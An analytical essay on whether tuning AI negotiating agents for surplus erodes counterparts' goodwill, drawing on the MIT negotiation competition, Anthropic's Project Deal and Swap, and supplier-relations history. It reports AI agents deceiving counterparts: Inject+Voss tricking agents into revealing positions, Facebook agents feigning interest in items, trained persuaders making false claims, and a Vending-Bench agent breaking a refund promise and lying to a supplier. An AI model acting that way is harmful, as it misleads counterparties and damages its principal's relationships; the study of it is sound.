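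These are correlations between prompts and results. Nobody assigned warmth at random, and an entrant who thought to ask for empathy may also have written clearer instructions about everything else. The equation includes only warmth and dominance, so it doesn't adjust for this. An experimenter could get stronger evidence by adding the same friendly paragraph to a random half of the prompts. The warmth of the prompts did carry over into the transcripts, where its correlation with how often the agent expressed gratitude was 0.67.

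### Choosing the agent that claimed the most

The competition is also a small test of choosing a negotiator by a single score. A company that chose among the 197 agents by value claimed would have picked Inject+Voss, which tricked its counterparts into revealing their positions. Those counterparts' ratings put it in the bottom 4th percentile for subjective value. Its creator reported working for a company that provides AI negotiation to large corporations.

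If value claimed and subjective value were unrelated, the top agent would have scored that low only about one time in 25. But Vaccaro and colleagues presumably singled out Inject+Voss partly because the contrast was striking, and one agent can't establish a correlation. Its low ratings may also come more from its particular trick than from its pursuit of value, so a price-tuned agent that found no such trick might do much less harm.

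NegoMate, the best agent on the combined criteria, did well on every reported measure. It reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 99th percentile for value created, the 97th for counterparts' subjective value and the 93rd for value claimed. Its prompt made it write out an analysis before negotiating, covering its goals, the importance of each issue, its walk-away point and what the other side probably wanted. It also had safeguards to keep this analysis from the counterpart.

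NegoMate's results fit the earlier point that surplus and goodwill can improve together while many competing agents negotiate poorly. But NegoMate ranked at the 93rd percentile of 197 agents on value claimed, so about 14 agents claimed more. A company choosing an agent on value claimed alone would have passed over NegoMate and had no reason to look at the ratings of the agents above it.

Such a contest is cheap to run, because a thousand chair negotiations cost about 90 cents at the prices Vaccaro and colleagues list for GPT-4o-mini. The whole final round of that scenario would have cost about $35. The researchers also estimated from the preliminary round that, with 100 to 200 negotiations per agent, the same prompt would typically win at least 95% of the time. Luck therefore has little influence on which agent a company keeps, so if goodwill and surplus are negatively correlated, the contest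 selects more strongly against goodwill.

### When the other side rarely walks away

The warm agents' overall advantage depends on how common impasses are. NegoMate's 81% agreement rate was among the highest of all the agents, so failed negotiations were common. The standard instructions reminded every agent that it could walk away. In Liang and Xu's simulated supply chain, by contrast, the models reached agreement 98.9% of the time. If both invented agents reached agreement at that rate, as in the last row of the table above, the cold agent would lead by almost 200 points.

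Jared Curhan, one of the researchers behind the competition, gave Walsh a similar warning about real negotiations. He said warmth may matter less when one side is much more powerful, because a party with very poor alternatives may stay at the table even if treated badly. A large retailer could therefore test a cold agent on small suppliers and see almost no increase in impasses, even if the suppliers resented it and planned to leave as soon as they found another customer.

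The competition may also exaggerate the benefit of warmth for companies that use stronger models. It used GPT-4o-mini, a budget model even in 2024, whereas *PieArena* (2026) reported that the best language agents now negotiate as well as MBA students. If stronger models understand each other's offers better, fewer of their negotiations should fail needlessly, so warmth would save fewer deals. But stronger models could also be more sensitive to how a counterpart treats them, which would make warmth more useful. Rerunning the same 197 prompts on a current model would help show whether the benefit changes, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggested using the prompts in simulations under other technical settings.

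### What the counterparts' ratings measure

In the main competition, the ratings of subjective value were GPT-4o-mini's answers to a questionnaire after a negotiation. Agents had no later chance to do a favour for a counterpart they rated well, or to refuse a rush order from one they disliked, such as Inject+Voss.

To see whether people would respond the same way, Vaccaro and colleagues also had them negotiate with the agents and fill in the questionnaire. By their early write-up, 259 people had completed 1,550 negotiations. The correlation between human and AI ratings was 0.54, which the researchers took as a sign that their findings about warmth also apply when an agent negotiates with a person.

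That conclusion goes somewhat further than the comparison supports. Each point in the researchers' chart is one human participant, with the human ratings on one axis and the AI ratings on the other. The correlation therefore seems to show that people and AI agents enjoyed the same negotiations, but it doesn't directly show that an agent rated well by other agents will also be rated well by people. The researchers estimated that a reliable ranking would need at least 100 human negotiations per agent, or 19,700 for all the final agents, and they had less than a tenth of that.

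Results on value claimed may carry over to people even less well. Walsh noted that people would probably recognise Inject+Voss's request as inappropriate. Inject+Voss might therefore lose most of its price advantage against a human sales manager, and it could also lose her trust by trying.

Companies that replace human buyers with AI also need to compare the two directly, because even the warmest agent in a contest between AI agents could be colder than the buyer it replaces. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, where language models, statistical agents and 216 people played the same bargaining game. A version with returning players could test how much goodwill a company would lose by replacing its human buyer.

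### Anthropic's experiments with its employees

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested AI negotiators among coworkers with real goods to trade. In December 2025, 69 employees in San Francisco told Claude what they wanted to sell or buy and what prices they had in mind, and they could also tell it how to negotiate. These interviews lasted less than ten minutes, and the agents then traded on Slack without consulting anyone. Each participant had a budget of $100. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

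Some participants wanted a tough agent, and one told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first" when buying. Another participant noted that they would be trading with coworkers and wanted "to be thought of as nice and not a haggler". For that participant, saving a few dollars on a used book could easily matter less than staying on good terms with a colleague.

To study the effect of such instructions, Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify the participants who had asked for aggressive bargaining. Their items were 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.43). The items they sold went for about $6 more, but these sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for this, the difference shrank to about $1 and was no longer significant. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than others,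 which was also not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.78).

This evidence is too weak to show that toughness gains nothing and that a polite agent therefore gives up nothing. The p-value for buyers implies a standard error of about $2, so the data are compatible with aggressive instructions saving a buyer about $3 per item or costing the buyer more than $4. The median item sold for $12, so a saving of $3 would be large. Participants also chose their own instructions, and those who asked for aggressive agents may have differed in other ways, as their asking prices suggest.

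Anthropic assigned the models more carefully. It ran the market four times with the same interviews, although only one run led to real exchanges. In two runs, all the agents used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. When a seller's agent used Opus, the same item sold for $2.68 more on average, and when a buyer's agent used Opus, it cost $2.45 less. One broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku was selling and $65 when Opus was.

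Anthropic concluded that the model mattered much more than the instructions. The estimates are consistent with this, but the range for aggressive buyers includes a saving as large as the one from using Opus. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the model matters, but it leaves the size of the instructions' effect uncertain.

The participants mostly didn't notice when they had the weaker model. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of the mixed runs and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. They also rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair, with averages of 4.05 and 4.06. On that scale 1 meant unfair to one party and 7 meant unfair to the other, so an average near 4 could also come from unfair deals in both directions.

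People are less likely to resent a loss they don't notice, so a company that switched to a stronger model might pay less without annoying its suppliers, at least until they compared prices. But business suppliers are likely to check prices more closely than people trading secondhand goods for fun. If a supplier finds out it has been getting worse terms than its competitors, it may blame the buyer for all its past contracts at once.

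Anthropic's published results cover how satisfied participants were with their deals and their own agents, but not how they felt about the colleagues on the other side. It is therefore unknown whether the person who wanted to seem nice came across that way. The company could have asked participants afterwards whose agent they would like to deal with again, or whether anyone had seemed greedy.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away. After a short interview with each employee about their tastes, Claude agents swapped the books for them. Each participant also ranked ten books, and their agent's ranking agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic found that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented.

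Anthropic then reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did. This is better evidence than *Project Deal* provided, because the researchers varied the instructions themselves instead of relying on what participants happened to ask for. Still, a smaller effect on results doesn't imply a smaller effect on goodwill. An instruction to be rude could leave an agent's share of the surplus almost unchanged and still make its counterparts unwilling to deal with it again.

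After a short interview of a few minutes, an agent was only moderately good at predicting which of two books its principal would prefer. It would probably learn even less about the value the person placed on relationships, such as which colleagues they wanted to impress and how much money that was worth to them, unless the person thought to mention it.

### Training on the results

Training can make a negotiator ruthless even when no prompt tells it to be, so engineers can't fix the behaviour by deleting an instruction. In a well-known early example from 2017, Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook trained neural networks to negotiate over how to divide a few books, hats and balls. Each side knew how many points the items were worth to itself but not to the other side. The researchers first trained a model to imitate human negotiators, then used reinforcement learning to increase the points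 it won when negotiating against a fixed copy of the imitator.

Some of the trained agents pretended to want an item that was worthless to them so they could concede it later. The researchers hadn't programmed this tactic, but the agents were rewarded only for their own points, so they had no reason to be sincere. A counterpart that fell for the trick would probably leave satisfied, and the damage would come later, if it found out that the agent had never wanted the item.

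In the more recent *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social-media users. The models became more persuasive in most cases, but many of them also made more deceptive claims, even though they were instructed to stick to the truth. This is close to Goodhart drift, with honesty as the unrewarded quality. However, the audiences were language models playing human roles, and the trained models wrote persuasive messages rather than bargaining over terms. The study also doesn't show how real customers would react to learning that a sales pitch had misled them.

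Similar methods are now available for bargaining. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026) introduced a benchmark with nine settings, including deception and monopoly, and a framework that gives agents feedback based on their utility. They score an agent on its own utility, its negotiating power and what they call its acquisition ratio, and they describe these scores as aligned with human preferences. A good score on the terms would reflect only part of what the *Project Deal* participant who didn't want to look like a haggler needed from an agent.

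Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) designed a study that can test whether such training changes an agent's honesty. They study both prompted agents and agents with further training in simulated negotiations between a buyer and a seller. Sometimes both sides know everything relevant, sometimes one side knows more, and sometimes each is uncertain about the other. The researchers measure how often an agent discloses, withholds or falsifies information, and how readily it believes its counterpart.

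Honesty is useful to measure because some false statements come to light after the deal. If a buyer's agent claims that a rival has offered the parts for $95,000, the supplier may hear from the rival a month later that it never made an offer. A rating collected at signing would miss the resulting loss of trust, but a researcher who knows both sides' private information can count false claims immediately.

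### Repeated dealings

Goodwill only has an effect when the parties meet again, and experiments with AI negotiators have mostly left out repeat meetings, a practice that predates language models. The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition is an academic contest for bargaining software. In most earlier editions of its main league, the organisers restarted every agent before each negotiation, so it had no information about earlier sessions.

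Some simulations run long enough for an agent to deal with the same business more than once. In Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs, an agent runs a vending business for a simulated year, ordering stock from suppliers and handling customers' complaints. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported on a run in which Claude Opus 4.6 was told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. The agent promised a customer a refund but didn't pay it. It also told a supplier that it bought from no one else, while ordering from others.

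These incidents show that a capable model with a financial goal may treat business partners badly even when nobody tells it to lie. They don't show whether the lies helped the agent or how much they harmed it. The benchmark score is the account balance at the end of the year, so a broken promise lowers it only if the simulated customer or supplier reacts before then. The incidents that Andon Labs described also included no matching agent with gentler instructions, so the behaviour can't be attributed to the wording of the goal alone.

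None of these studies measured goodwill over repeated dealings while someone tuned an agent on surplus. To do so, researchers could start with the agents from the MIT competition, keep the ones that claimed the most value, generate variations on them, and repeat this for several rounds. After each round, the surviving agents would negotiate with the same counterparts, who would remember how earlier versions had treated them. The counterparts would then be asked for a costly favour that no contract required, such as a rush delivery, and the researchers would record how many agreed.

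A second group of agents would go through the same number of rounds with the winners picked at random. If the counterparts became less helpful only toward the agents selected on value, the selection would be responsible. Language models could play the counterparts in a first version, but their willingness to help would depend on how the researchers had set up their memory and incentives. The researchers would need human counterparts to learn much about real suppliers.

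Vaccaro and colleagues suggested studying agents that can refer to past negotiations. They were unsure whether warmth would become more advantageous as trust built up, or whether the best agents would switch between warmth and dominance from one negotiation to the next.

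## Whether the drift can happen when no principal chooses it

Facebook's trained agents learned to feign interest in worthless items, though the researchers never asked them to. Tuning might similarly erode goodwill without anyone deciding that it should, but whether that is possible depends partly on what counts as deciding.

### Four senses of choosing

A company can *intend* to lose a supplier's goodwill, for instance by humiliating it to make other suppliers afraid to argue. It can *knowingly accept* the loss without seeking it, as a dentist accepts that drilling will hurt. It can also *fail to foresee* the loss, or *leave the decision to someone else*, such as a software vendor, which may itself intend the loss, accept it or fail to foresee it.

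A principal chooses the loss only if it intends the loss or knowingly accepts it. A company that fails to foresee the loss has not chosen it, though it may still be to blame, especially if a few phone calls to suppliers would have revealed the problem. Three invented principals show how these cases differ.

A shop owner tells an AI agent to "get a good price" on shelving. An employee given the same instruction would have understood that it didn't include lying. The agent invents a rival quote and gets a discount. The owner failed to foresee the harm to her relationship with the supplier, and she neither intended nor accepted it. But because she said so little, she left the trade-off between price and goodwill to the agent and whoever tuned it.

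A purchasing director who compares five vendors and picks the one with the best savings record makes a more definite choice than the shop owner did. How close he comes to accepting the loss depends on that record. Average savings of 3% could come from trades that help both sides. If the winning vendor saves 15% where its competitors save 3%, he has good reason to suspect that the savings come at suppliers' expense. If he suspects this and signs anyway, he has more or less accepted the loss.

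Suppose a hospital's buyer asks her agent to be kind to a small supplier that once helped the hospital through a shortage, but the agent's vendor has already tuned it to maximize surplus. The agent writes gentler messages, yet it still waits until the supplier is short of cash and then takes most of the surplus. The buyer didn't choose this outcome. If the vendor knew its tuning had this effect, the vendor chose it. But if the vendor ran an automatic prompt search and looked only at prices, nobody chose it.

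A loss that nobody chose at first becomes a choice once someone finds out about it and could act. If the shop owner learns that her supplier is offended and keeps using the agent as before, she knowingly accepts the damage.

### The argument

The case that goodwill can fall without anyone choosing it has four premises:

1. Tuning selects agents by their legible results.
2. In the range where the tuning takes place, changes that raise those results lower goodwill.
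3. The principal neither sees this loss nor specifies it.
4. Nothing corrects the loss in time.

Therefore goodwill falls, though no principal chose that.

Premises 1 and 2 are enough to make goodwill fall, at least for a while. Premise 3 means that no principal chose the fall, and premise 4 makes it last. If premise 4 were false, goodwill would recover. To conclude that *nobody* chose the loss, one would also have to assume that the vendor was as ignorant as the principals.

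### Selecting by what the company can count

Companies don't choose agents purely by numbers. A manager may reject a version of an agent because its messages embarrass her, however much money it saves. *a16z对话*, by 鲍, reports an October 2026 podcast interview in which Vladimir Keil described a more regular form of human judgment. Keil is chief executive of Lio, a start-up that sells AI purchasing agents. At first, Lio's agent only drafts a suggestion for each round of a negotiation. A person checks it before it goes out, and Lio uses that person's feedback to improve the agent. A buyer who kept softening the drafts would be teaching the agent to write softer messages, a quality that prices don't measure.

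Word of mouth can also carry information that benchmark scores leave out. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) surveyed how agents that search, negotiate and buy for people could change markets. They expect customers to choose agents using personal recommendations as well as benchmarks, and to worry, with reason, that developers will game the benchmarks. One purchasing manager might well tell another that her suppliers hated a particular agent.

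These checks weaken the first premise but don't remove it. Reviewers throw out the versions they dislike, and the company ranks the rest by price. They will probably catch an insult, but a request for 30 more days to pay looks routine, and the reviewer may have her own savings target. Companies also review less as the agent succeeds. Keil said that as customers come to trust the agent, they let it negotiate alone over tens or even hundreds of thousands of dollars, up from a few thousand at first. Their trust presumably rests on the results they can see.

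### Whether better results cost goodwill

The evidence for the second premise is mixed, since warm agents often did better in the MIT competition. The premise is more plausible once impasses are rare and the agent already finds the available joint gains.

AI agents can also gain surplus by spending time on negotiation that human buyers usually can't. Shahidi and colleagues point out that an agent's time costs almost nothing, so it can open talks earlier, hold many at once and keep each one going for longer. Their example is starting to negotiate a summer rental a year and a half ahead. If the landlord is a person, every extra round takes up her time. An agent that wins another $50 by outlasting her scores higher, but she may decide not to deal with its owner again.

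One objection is that many of these negotiations have no goodwill to lose. Keil said that large companies used to ignore purchases below $50,000 because nobody had time to negotiate them, so a start-up could bill one of them $40,000 and expect to be paid without haggling. He thinks even an imperfect negotiating agent carries almost no risk, since it is better than not negotiating at all. In *Estimate your ROI with AI negotiation*, Pactum similarly promises savings from thousands of suppliers that buyers could never have dealt with by hand.

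For office supplies and other goods that many firms sell, Keil is probably right. If a supplier of printer paper takes offence, the buyer can find another in an afternoon. Walmart's small suppliers seem to have gained something, because they previously faced take-it-or-leave-it contracts.

Unlike those suppliers, the start-up with the $40,000 bill used to name its price and get it, and now it has to argue. Hart and Schweitzer's experiments suggest that introducing haggling can do harm even where nobody thought there was a relationship. The saving can also disappear without any resentment. If the start-up learns that the agent takes 3% off every bill, it can ask for about $41,240 next time and still get $40,000.

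The size of a contract is also a poor guide to how much the buyer depends on the supplier. In the same interview, Keil said that one part arriving two weeks late could cost the builder of an aircraft or a data centre hundreds of millions of dollars. Some of those parts must be cheap, and a company that sorts its suppliers by annual spending will put the maker of a $20,000 part that can delay the whole project in the same group as the printer-paper supplier.

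Companies also tend to extend AI negotiation beyond small purchases. Revilla and Saenz found that most start with simple, repeatable purchases, and that Walmart quickly went beyond the categories it tried first. Lio keeps engineers involved in supply contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so its customers haven't left everything to AI. But an agent that spent its first two years on easily replaced suppliers will have had little chance to learn how to treat more important ones.

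### What the principal sees and specifies

A principal who cares about goodwill could simply say so. In practice, briefings tend to be short, like the interviews in Anthropic's experiments.

Shahidi and colleagues distinguish two ways a briefing can fail. People may be unable to state everything they want fully or consistently, and the agent may misunderstand what they do state. Both problems grow with the number of things that matter. Someone selling a house mainly wants a high price and a quick sale, while someone buying one may care about the commute, the schools, the neighbours, the layout and much else. Buying parts is much more like buying a house if the buyer also cares how each supplier will behave in a shortage. A manager who doesn't realise this will think a short briefing is enough, because a few numbers can seem to cover the purchase.

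When the principal gives no instructions, the agent follows its default settings. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its customers. Bowling-shoe agents take almost no effort to set up and may perform better on their own platform, but they can steer results towards the platform's interests. A customer can often change a default, but only if she knows it exists and has some idea of how it affects her suppliers.

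#### What vendors get paid for

Vendors have little reason to draw attention to the loss. Pactum claims in *Indirect procurement Run autonomously* that "Pactum pays for itself. In savings on every deal." In 2021, one of its two fee plans included a share of the customer's first-year gains. Its current pricing is less clear. Gartner, a research company that lists reviews of business software, describes a usage-based subscription. Procurement AI Agents, an anonymous comparison site, says that Pactum publishes no prices and typically combines an access fee with a share of documented savings. Gartner is the more reliable source, but Pactum gives customised quotes, so both descriptions could fit some customers.

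A fee linked to savings gives the vendor a direct reason to prefer the tougher of two versions of its software. A subscription gives a weaker reason, since customers renew only if the product seems worth its cost, and savings are the easiest way to show that. Vendors also have some reason to make the talks pleasant for suppliers, because a supplier that refuses to talk to the software produces no savings, and Pactum advertises how many suppliers prefer it. But this doesn't give them a reason to go easy on the terms.

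Savings also sound more impressive than goodwill. Keil said that cutting purchasing costs by 1% does as much for profit as raising sales by 10%. This is true of a company that has a 10% profit margin and spends about as much on purchases as it earns in revenue, but few companies fit that description. If purchases come to half of revenue, the same cut is worth a 5% rise in sales. That is still striking, and no vendor can offer a finance director a similar conversion for suppliers' willingness to help.

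#### Value capture

The director may also stop looking for anything beyond the savings figure. *Value Capture* (2024), by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, describes how a person or group starts with values that are rich, subtle or still forming, then enters a setting, often an institution, that offers a simpler version of those values, usually a number. The simple version comes to dominate their decisions without being adjusted to their own circumstances. In one of Nguyen's examples, two people took a long-planned European holiday with a friend but skipped the opera and dinners because they hadn't reached the step goals on their fitness trackers.

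People can use a number as a tool without value capture. Someone might count steps for three months, ask whether she feels healthier, and stop counting if she doesn't. She is still judging by her own idea of health. Nguyen contrasts this with *application capture*, in which people still describe their values as before but judge every actual case by the metric. A purchasing director might sincerely say that he wants reliable long-term partners, yet judge whether he has had a good year only by the savings dashboard.

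Value capture is also different from working under a bad incentive. Nguyen draws on a study of the *US News & World Report* rankings of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Many schools had to chase a higher rank or lose donations and applicants, whatever their administrators believed. Many students, by contrast, came to treat the top-ranked school that would take them as the best school for them. A purchasing director who pursues savings for his bonus but regrets the damage is like the administrators. Premise 3 is false of him because he sees the loss, but it fits a director who has come to judge deals by their savings, as the students judged schools by their rank.

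Nguyen says that groups can be captured too, and mentions governments that worked to improve their rank on the United Nations' Human Development Index even though no concrete reward depended on it. He doesn't discuss purchasing departments, so extending his idea to them is a guess, but a reasonable one, because a live display of savings is as clear and as constantly visible as a step count.

When goodwill falls, the company has to do without the rush delivery, even if the director no longer cares about goodwill. By his new standards, the damage to the relationship isn't a loss in itself, but the company's owners may still value goodwill as much as they always did.

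#### Whether picking a metric is a choice

A critic could reply that the director freely chose to judge his vendors by savings, and so chose the consequences too. An experienced buyer also knows that squeezing suppliers makes them less helpful, as the businessmen in Macaulay's 1963 study did.

Nguyen accepts that people often adopt metrics willingly, and even in the hope of being changed by them. He compares this to clicking "agree" on the licence for a new phone, where the user consents to the whole document but has almost no control over what is in it.

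The critic is right that the director is responsible for his metric, but it doesn't follow that he accepted this particular loss. He could know that hard bargaining can offend suppliers without knowing that the version his vendor released in June halved the number who would help in a shortage. He may have believed, as many vendors say, that the savings came from trades that suited both sides. But this defence gets weaker with every warning he receives. If he has heard suppliers complain, or has read that scores like his leave out goodwill, and still doesn't check, he is choosing to remain ignorant, which is close to accepting whatever he would have found.

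### Whether anything corrects the loss in time

Offended suppliers can quote higher prices next time or stop selling to the company, and either reaction should eventually worsen the agent's results. If this happened fast enough, tuning on price would protect goodwill by itself, because versions of the agent that annoyed suppliers would soon cost the company more.

The speed of this feedback depends on how often the parties meet. Suppose the manufacturer from the parts example tunes its agent every month, while its contracts last a year and some expire each month. A supplier that signs in March won't negotiate again until the following March, after the agent has been through twelve more rounds of tuning.

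Suppose also that the price starts at Agent A's $100,000 and that each round of tuning lowers it by $200. At renewal, a supplier adds $300 for every round of tuning that went into the version it dealt with the year before.

| Month | Saved by tougher bargaining | Added for last year's treatment | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 | $100,000 |
| 12 | $2,400 | $0 | $97,600 |
| 18 | $3,600 | $1,800 | $98,200 |
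| 24 | $4,800 | $3,600 | $98,800 |
| 36 | $7,200 | $7,200 | $100,000 |

For a year, every round looks like a success. The average price then rises by $100 a month, because suppliers add more to their prices in response to their earlier treatment than the latest round saves. After three years, the manufacturer pays the same price as at the start and has much less goodwill from its suppliers.

If the company relies on A/B tests, the tuning won't change direction in the thirteenth month. Each test compares this month's version with last month's, and both groups of suppliers add the same amount to their prices because of the year before. The extra charge therefore cancels out, and the newer version still wins by $200. The company will go on making its agent tougher while its average price climbs, until someone looks at prices over several years and works out that the agent is causing the increase.

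Suppliers that leave can be even harder to notice. If a supplier doesn't reply to the invitation to renew, no negotiation begins, and most scores count only negotiations that have begun.

Feedback works much better when deals are frequent. A haulage firm might bid for a company's loads every week. If it always deals with the same version of the agent and resents how it was treated in the first week, it will raise its price in the second. The month-long test will still be running, so the higher price will make the tougher version look worse. The fourth premise is therefore weak for weekly freight and much stronger for annual contracts.

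#### General Motors in the 1990s

General Motors had a similar experience with human buyers. In 1991 it had an operating loss of nearly $5 billion in North America. Its outside directors removed the chief executive the next year, and the new management put Ignacio López in charge of purchasing. He demanded that suppliers put all their contracts up for rebidding and deliver large gains in productivity.

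Surveys suggest that GM's relations with its suppliers got worse quickly. In 1989 GM scored higher than Ford and Chrysler on questions such as whether it would help a supplier before switching to a cheaper one. By 1993 suppliers felt they couldn't trust it. Helper and Henderson (2014), in *Management Practices, Relational Contracts, and the Decline of General Motors*, argue that trouble building informal agreements with suppliers and workers was an important reason for the company's decline. Its share of the American market fell from 46% in 1980 to 20% in 2009, when it went bankrupt.

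López can't account for much of that fall, since it had begun more than ten years before he took over. The most popular explanation is the cost of pensions and health care for retired workers, which one estimate put at $1,600 per car in 2005. Helper and Henderson think this explanation is seriously incomplete. In 2000, GM's cars sold for about $3,000 less than comparable Toyotas and Hondas, which Helper and Henderson put down to poor design and quality. GM's factories were also less productive. In 1986, a standard set of assembly tasks took 31 hours per car at a GM plant in Massachusetts and 16 at a Toyota plant in Japan. Even the drop in suppliers' trust has another possible cause, GM's 1991 announcement that it would close 21 plants.

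The GM case also doesn't show that goodwill can erode without a principal choosing it. López made his demands on purpose and almost certainly knew suppliers would dislike them, so GM knowingly accepted at least some loss of goodwill.

It does support the fourth premise, because repair took far longer than the damage. GM wanted closer relations with its suppliers, but they had heard such promises before. As early as 1982 its head of purchasing had called for "mutual trust and confidence", and in the same article one of its buyers said he still thought efficient purchasing meant having many vendors fighting over a job. GM did not have a production system based on informal cooperation broadly in place until well into the 2000s. If a company replaces a harsh AI agent with a gentle one, its suppliers may likewise take a few years to believe in the change.

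Toyota's example complicates the first premise. Toyota and Honda collected more data on their suppliers' performance than GM did and pushed suppliers very hard on cost. But they used the numbers mainly to find out why things went wrong, and didn't attach large rewards to any single target. A company can evidently measure a great deal without losing its suppliers' goodwill, as long as it doesn't simply keep whoever has the best numbers.

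### When principals compete

So far the manufacturer has borne the whole cost of its own agent's behaviour. Suppose now that it and a rival buy from the same suppliers. When either of them bargains harder, the suppliers earn less and keep fewer workers and machines free for rush orders, which hurts both customers. Agent B still saves its user $2,000 per supplier and still destroys $3,000 worth of help, but each company loses half of that help. The manufacturer's results, compared with both companies using Agent A, are as follows:

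| | Rival uses A | Rival uses B |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer uses A | $0 | −$1,500 |
| Manufacturer uses B | +$500 | −$1,000 |

Whatever the rival does, the manufacturer is $500 better off with B. The same is true of the rival, so both use B and both lose $1,000. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Two managers who fully understood the table would still choose B, knowingly accepting the damage from their own agents, even though neither wanted the result. Competition can therefore keep goodwill low even when the third premise is false.

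*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a related danger between the two sides of a single deal. Economists have long known that a negotiator can gain by sending a representative who is less eager to agree. The choice of human representatives is limited to those available, but an AI agent could in theory be given any preferences. The manufacturer might tell its agent to refuse anything below $12,000 of the $20,000 surplus, which works if the supplier will settle for $8,000. If the supplier gives its agent the same instruction, the demands add up to $24,000 and there is no deal. Hadfield and Koh warn that such choices could lead to a "race to the bottom" that destroys surplus. Companies would at least notice these failures, because impasses show up in their scores, but two agents that stop just short of an impasse could still leave both sides resentful.

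A simulation in Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* shows how sensible individual decisions can make a market worse for everyone. Customers looking for contractors increasingly used AI agents to send their enquiries. When every customer had an agent, contractors received five times as many messages, the share they answered fell from 48% to 2%, and the net benefit to the market fell by 88%. The cause was congestion, not resentment, but the structure is the same as in the table because each extra message helped its sender and harmed everyone else.

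Competition can also protect goodwill. A supplier with room for only one rush order will probably fill the one from the customer that treated it better. Helper and Henderson cite a study of American suppliers that sold to both Toyota and American carmakers. Between 1990 and 1996, the average supplier halved its defects on parts for Toyota but reduced them by only 26% for its largest American customer. Toyota also helped its suppliers solve production problems, so gratitude doesn't explain the whole gap, but the study shows that a supplier can serve two customers very differently. Whether competition helps or hurts depends on whether suppliers favor customers that treat them well or, as in the table, have less to offer all of them.

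### Agents that know what people want

Some writers expect AI agents to bring more of people's values into bargaining. The most ambitious case is *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* by Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind and wrote in a personal capacity. It starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that people could settle many conflicts through private deals if bargaining took little time or money. Krier imagines everyone having a personal agent that learns their circumstances and values over many conversations. It would know, for example, that its user tolerates loud music on Saturdays but not on Sundays. It could charge a diesel truck more to use a street where a child has asthma, and let a neighbour in labour through for free.

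Krier also cites research in which people wanted a negotiating agent to match their preferred tactics, their ethical limits and the public reputation they wanted. Such an agent would have taken into account that the Anthropic employee didn't want to seem like a haggler. If such agents work, the third premise fails, because they will act on the principal's concern for goodwill without a long briefing.

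Users might not even have to state the concern. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that a house-hunting agent could detect that its user keeps picking homes near parks and with large windows, and ask whether green space and light matter to her. Similarly, a grocer's agent could detect that he never haggles with the neighbour who sells him eggs.

Cheap bargaining could also turn some goodwill into contract terms. In the parts example, a willing supplier's help in shortages is worth $6,000 a year to the manufacturer. If the supplier could guarantee that help at a cost of $4,000, their agents might agree on a fee of $5,000, and each side would gain $1,000. The tuning process could then record the guarantee as a term of the contract. This won't work for promises that are hard to verify, such as whether the laundry really kept a van free. Krier admits that enforcing some small contracts might cost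 more than the contracts are worth, and hopes that automatic escrow and reputation systems can solve this.

But an agent can know what its user wants without knowing how to get it. The grocer's agent may be certain that he cares about his neighbour's goodwill and still not know whether asking for 10 cents off a dozen eggs will damage it. To learn that, the agent needs to see how she behaves over the following months, and that information arrives late or never. Better knowledge of preferences therefore does little to weaken the second and fourth premises.

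Krier calls designing an agent that is loyal to its user, and proving that it is, "the hardest part". He relies mainly on competition, expecting people to identify bad agents quickly and drop them when switching is almost free. That seems likely for an agent that overpays or books the wrong flight, but less likely for one that slowly makes its user unpopular. A neighbour who has become less friendly seldom explains that the cause was an argument between two agents over a fence six months earlier, and the user may have switched agents twice since then.

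## Putting relationship value into the objective

The most direct remedy is to score an agent on goodwill as well as surplus. After each negotiation, the company asks the supplier for a rating, and the tuning process ranks agents by

S + w × R

where *S* is the company's share of the surplus in dollars, *R* is the supplier's average rating and *w* is a weight in dollars per rating point. The weight is an exchange rate. At a *w* of $1,000, the company would give up as much as $1,000 on a contract to raise the rating by one point.

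Suppose suppliers in the parts example rate Agent A at 5.6 on a seven-point scale and Agent B at 4.8. A keeps $10,000 of the surplus and B keeps $12,000. Their scores are equal when *w* is $2,500, which is the difference in surplus ($2,000) divided by the difference in ratings (0.8).

| Weight per rating point | Agent A's score | Agent B's score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10,000 | $12,000 | B |
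| $1,000 | $15,600 | $16,800 | B |
| $2,500 | $24,000 | $24,000 | Tie |
| $3,750 | $31,000 | $30,000 | A |

The right weight for the rating is the dollar value of the later help that goes with one rating point. B's suppliers provide $3,000 less help a year than A's and rate B 0.8 points lower, so a point is worth $3,750. At that weight, A scores $1,000 higher than B, which is the true difference between the two agents.

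To calculate this weight, the manufacturer needs a long study to learn how much help it loses under B. The weight also varies between suppliers. For suppliers whose rush deliveries are worth only $3,000 each, B's damage to goodwill costs $300 a year and a rating point is worth $375. A company that used the $3,750 weight for these suppliers too would keep A and lose $1,700 on each contract. If suppliers gave both agents the same rating, as they might if B were courteous, no weight would put A ahead.

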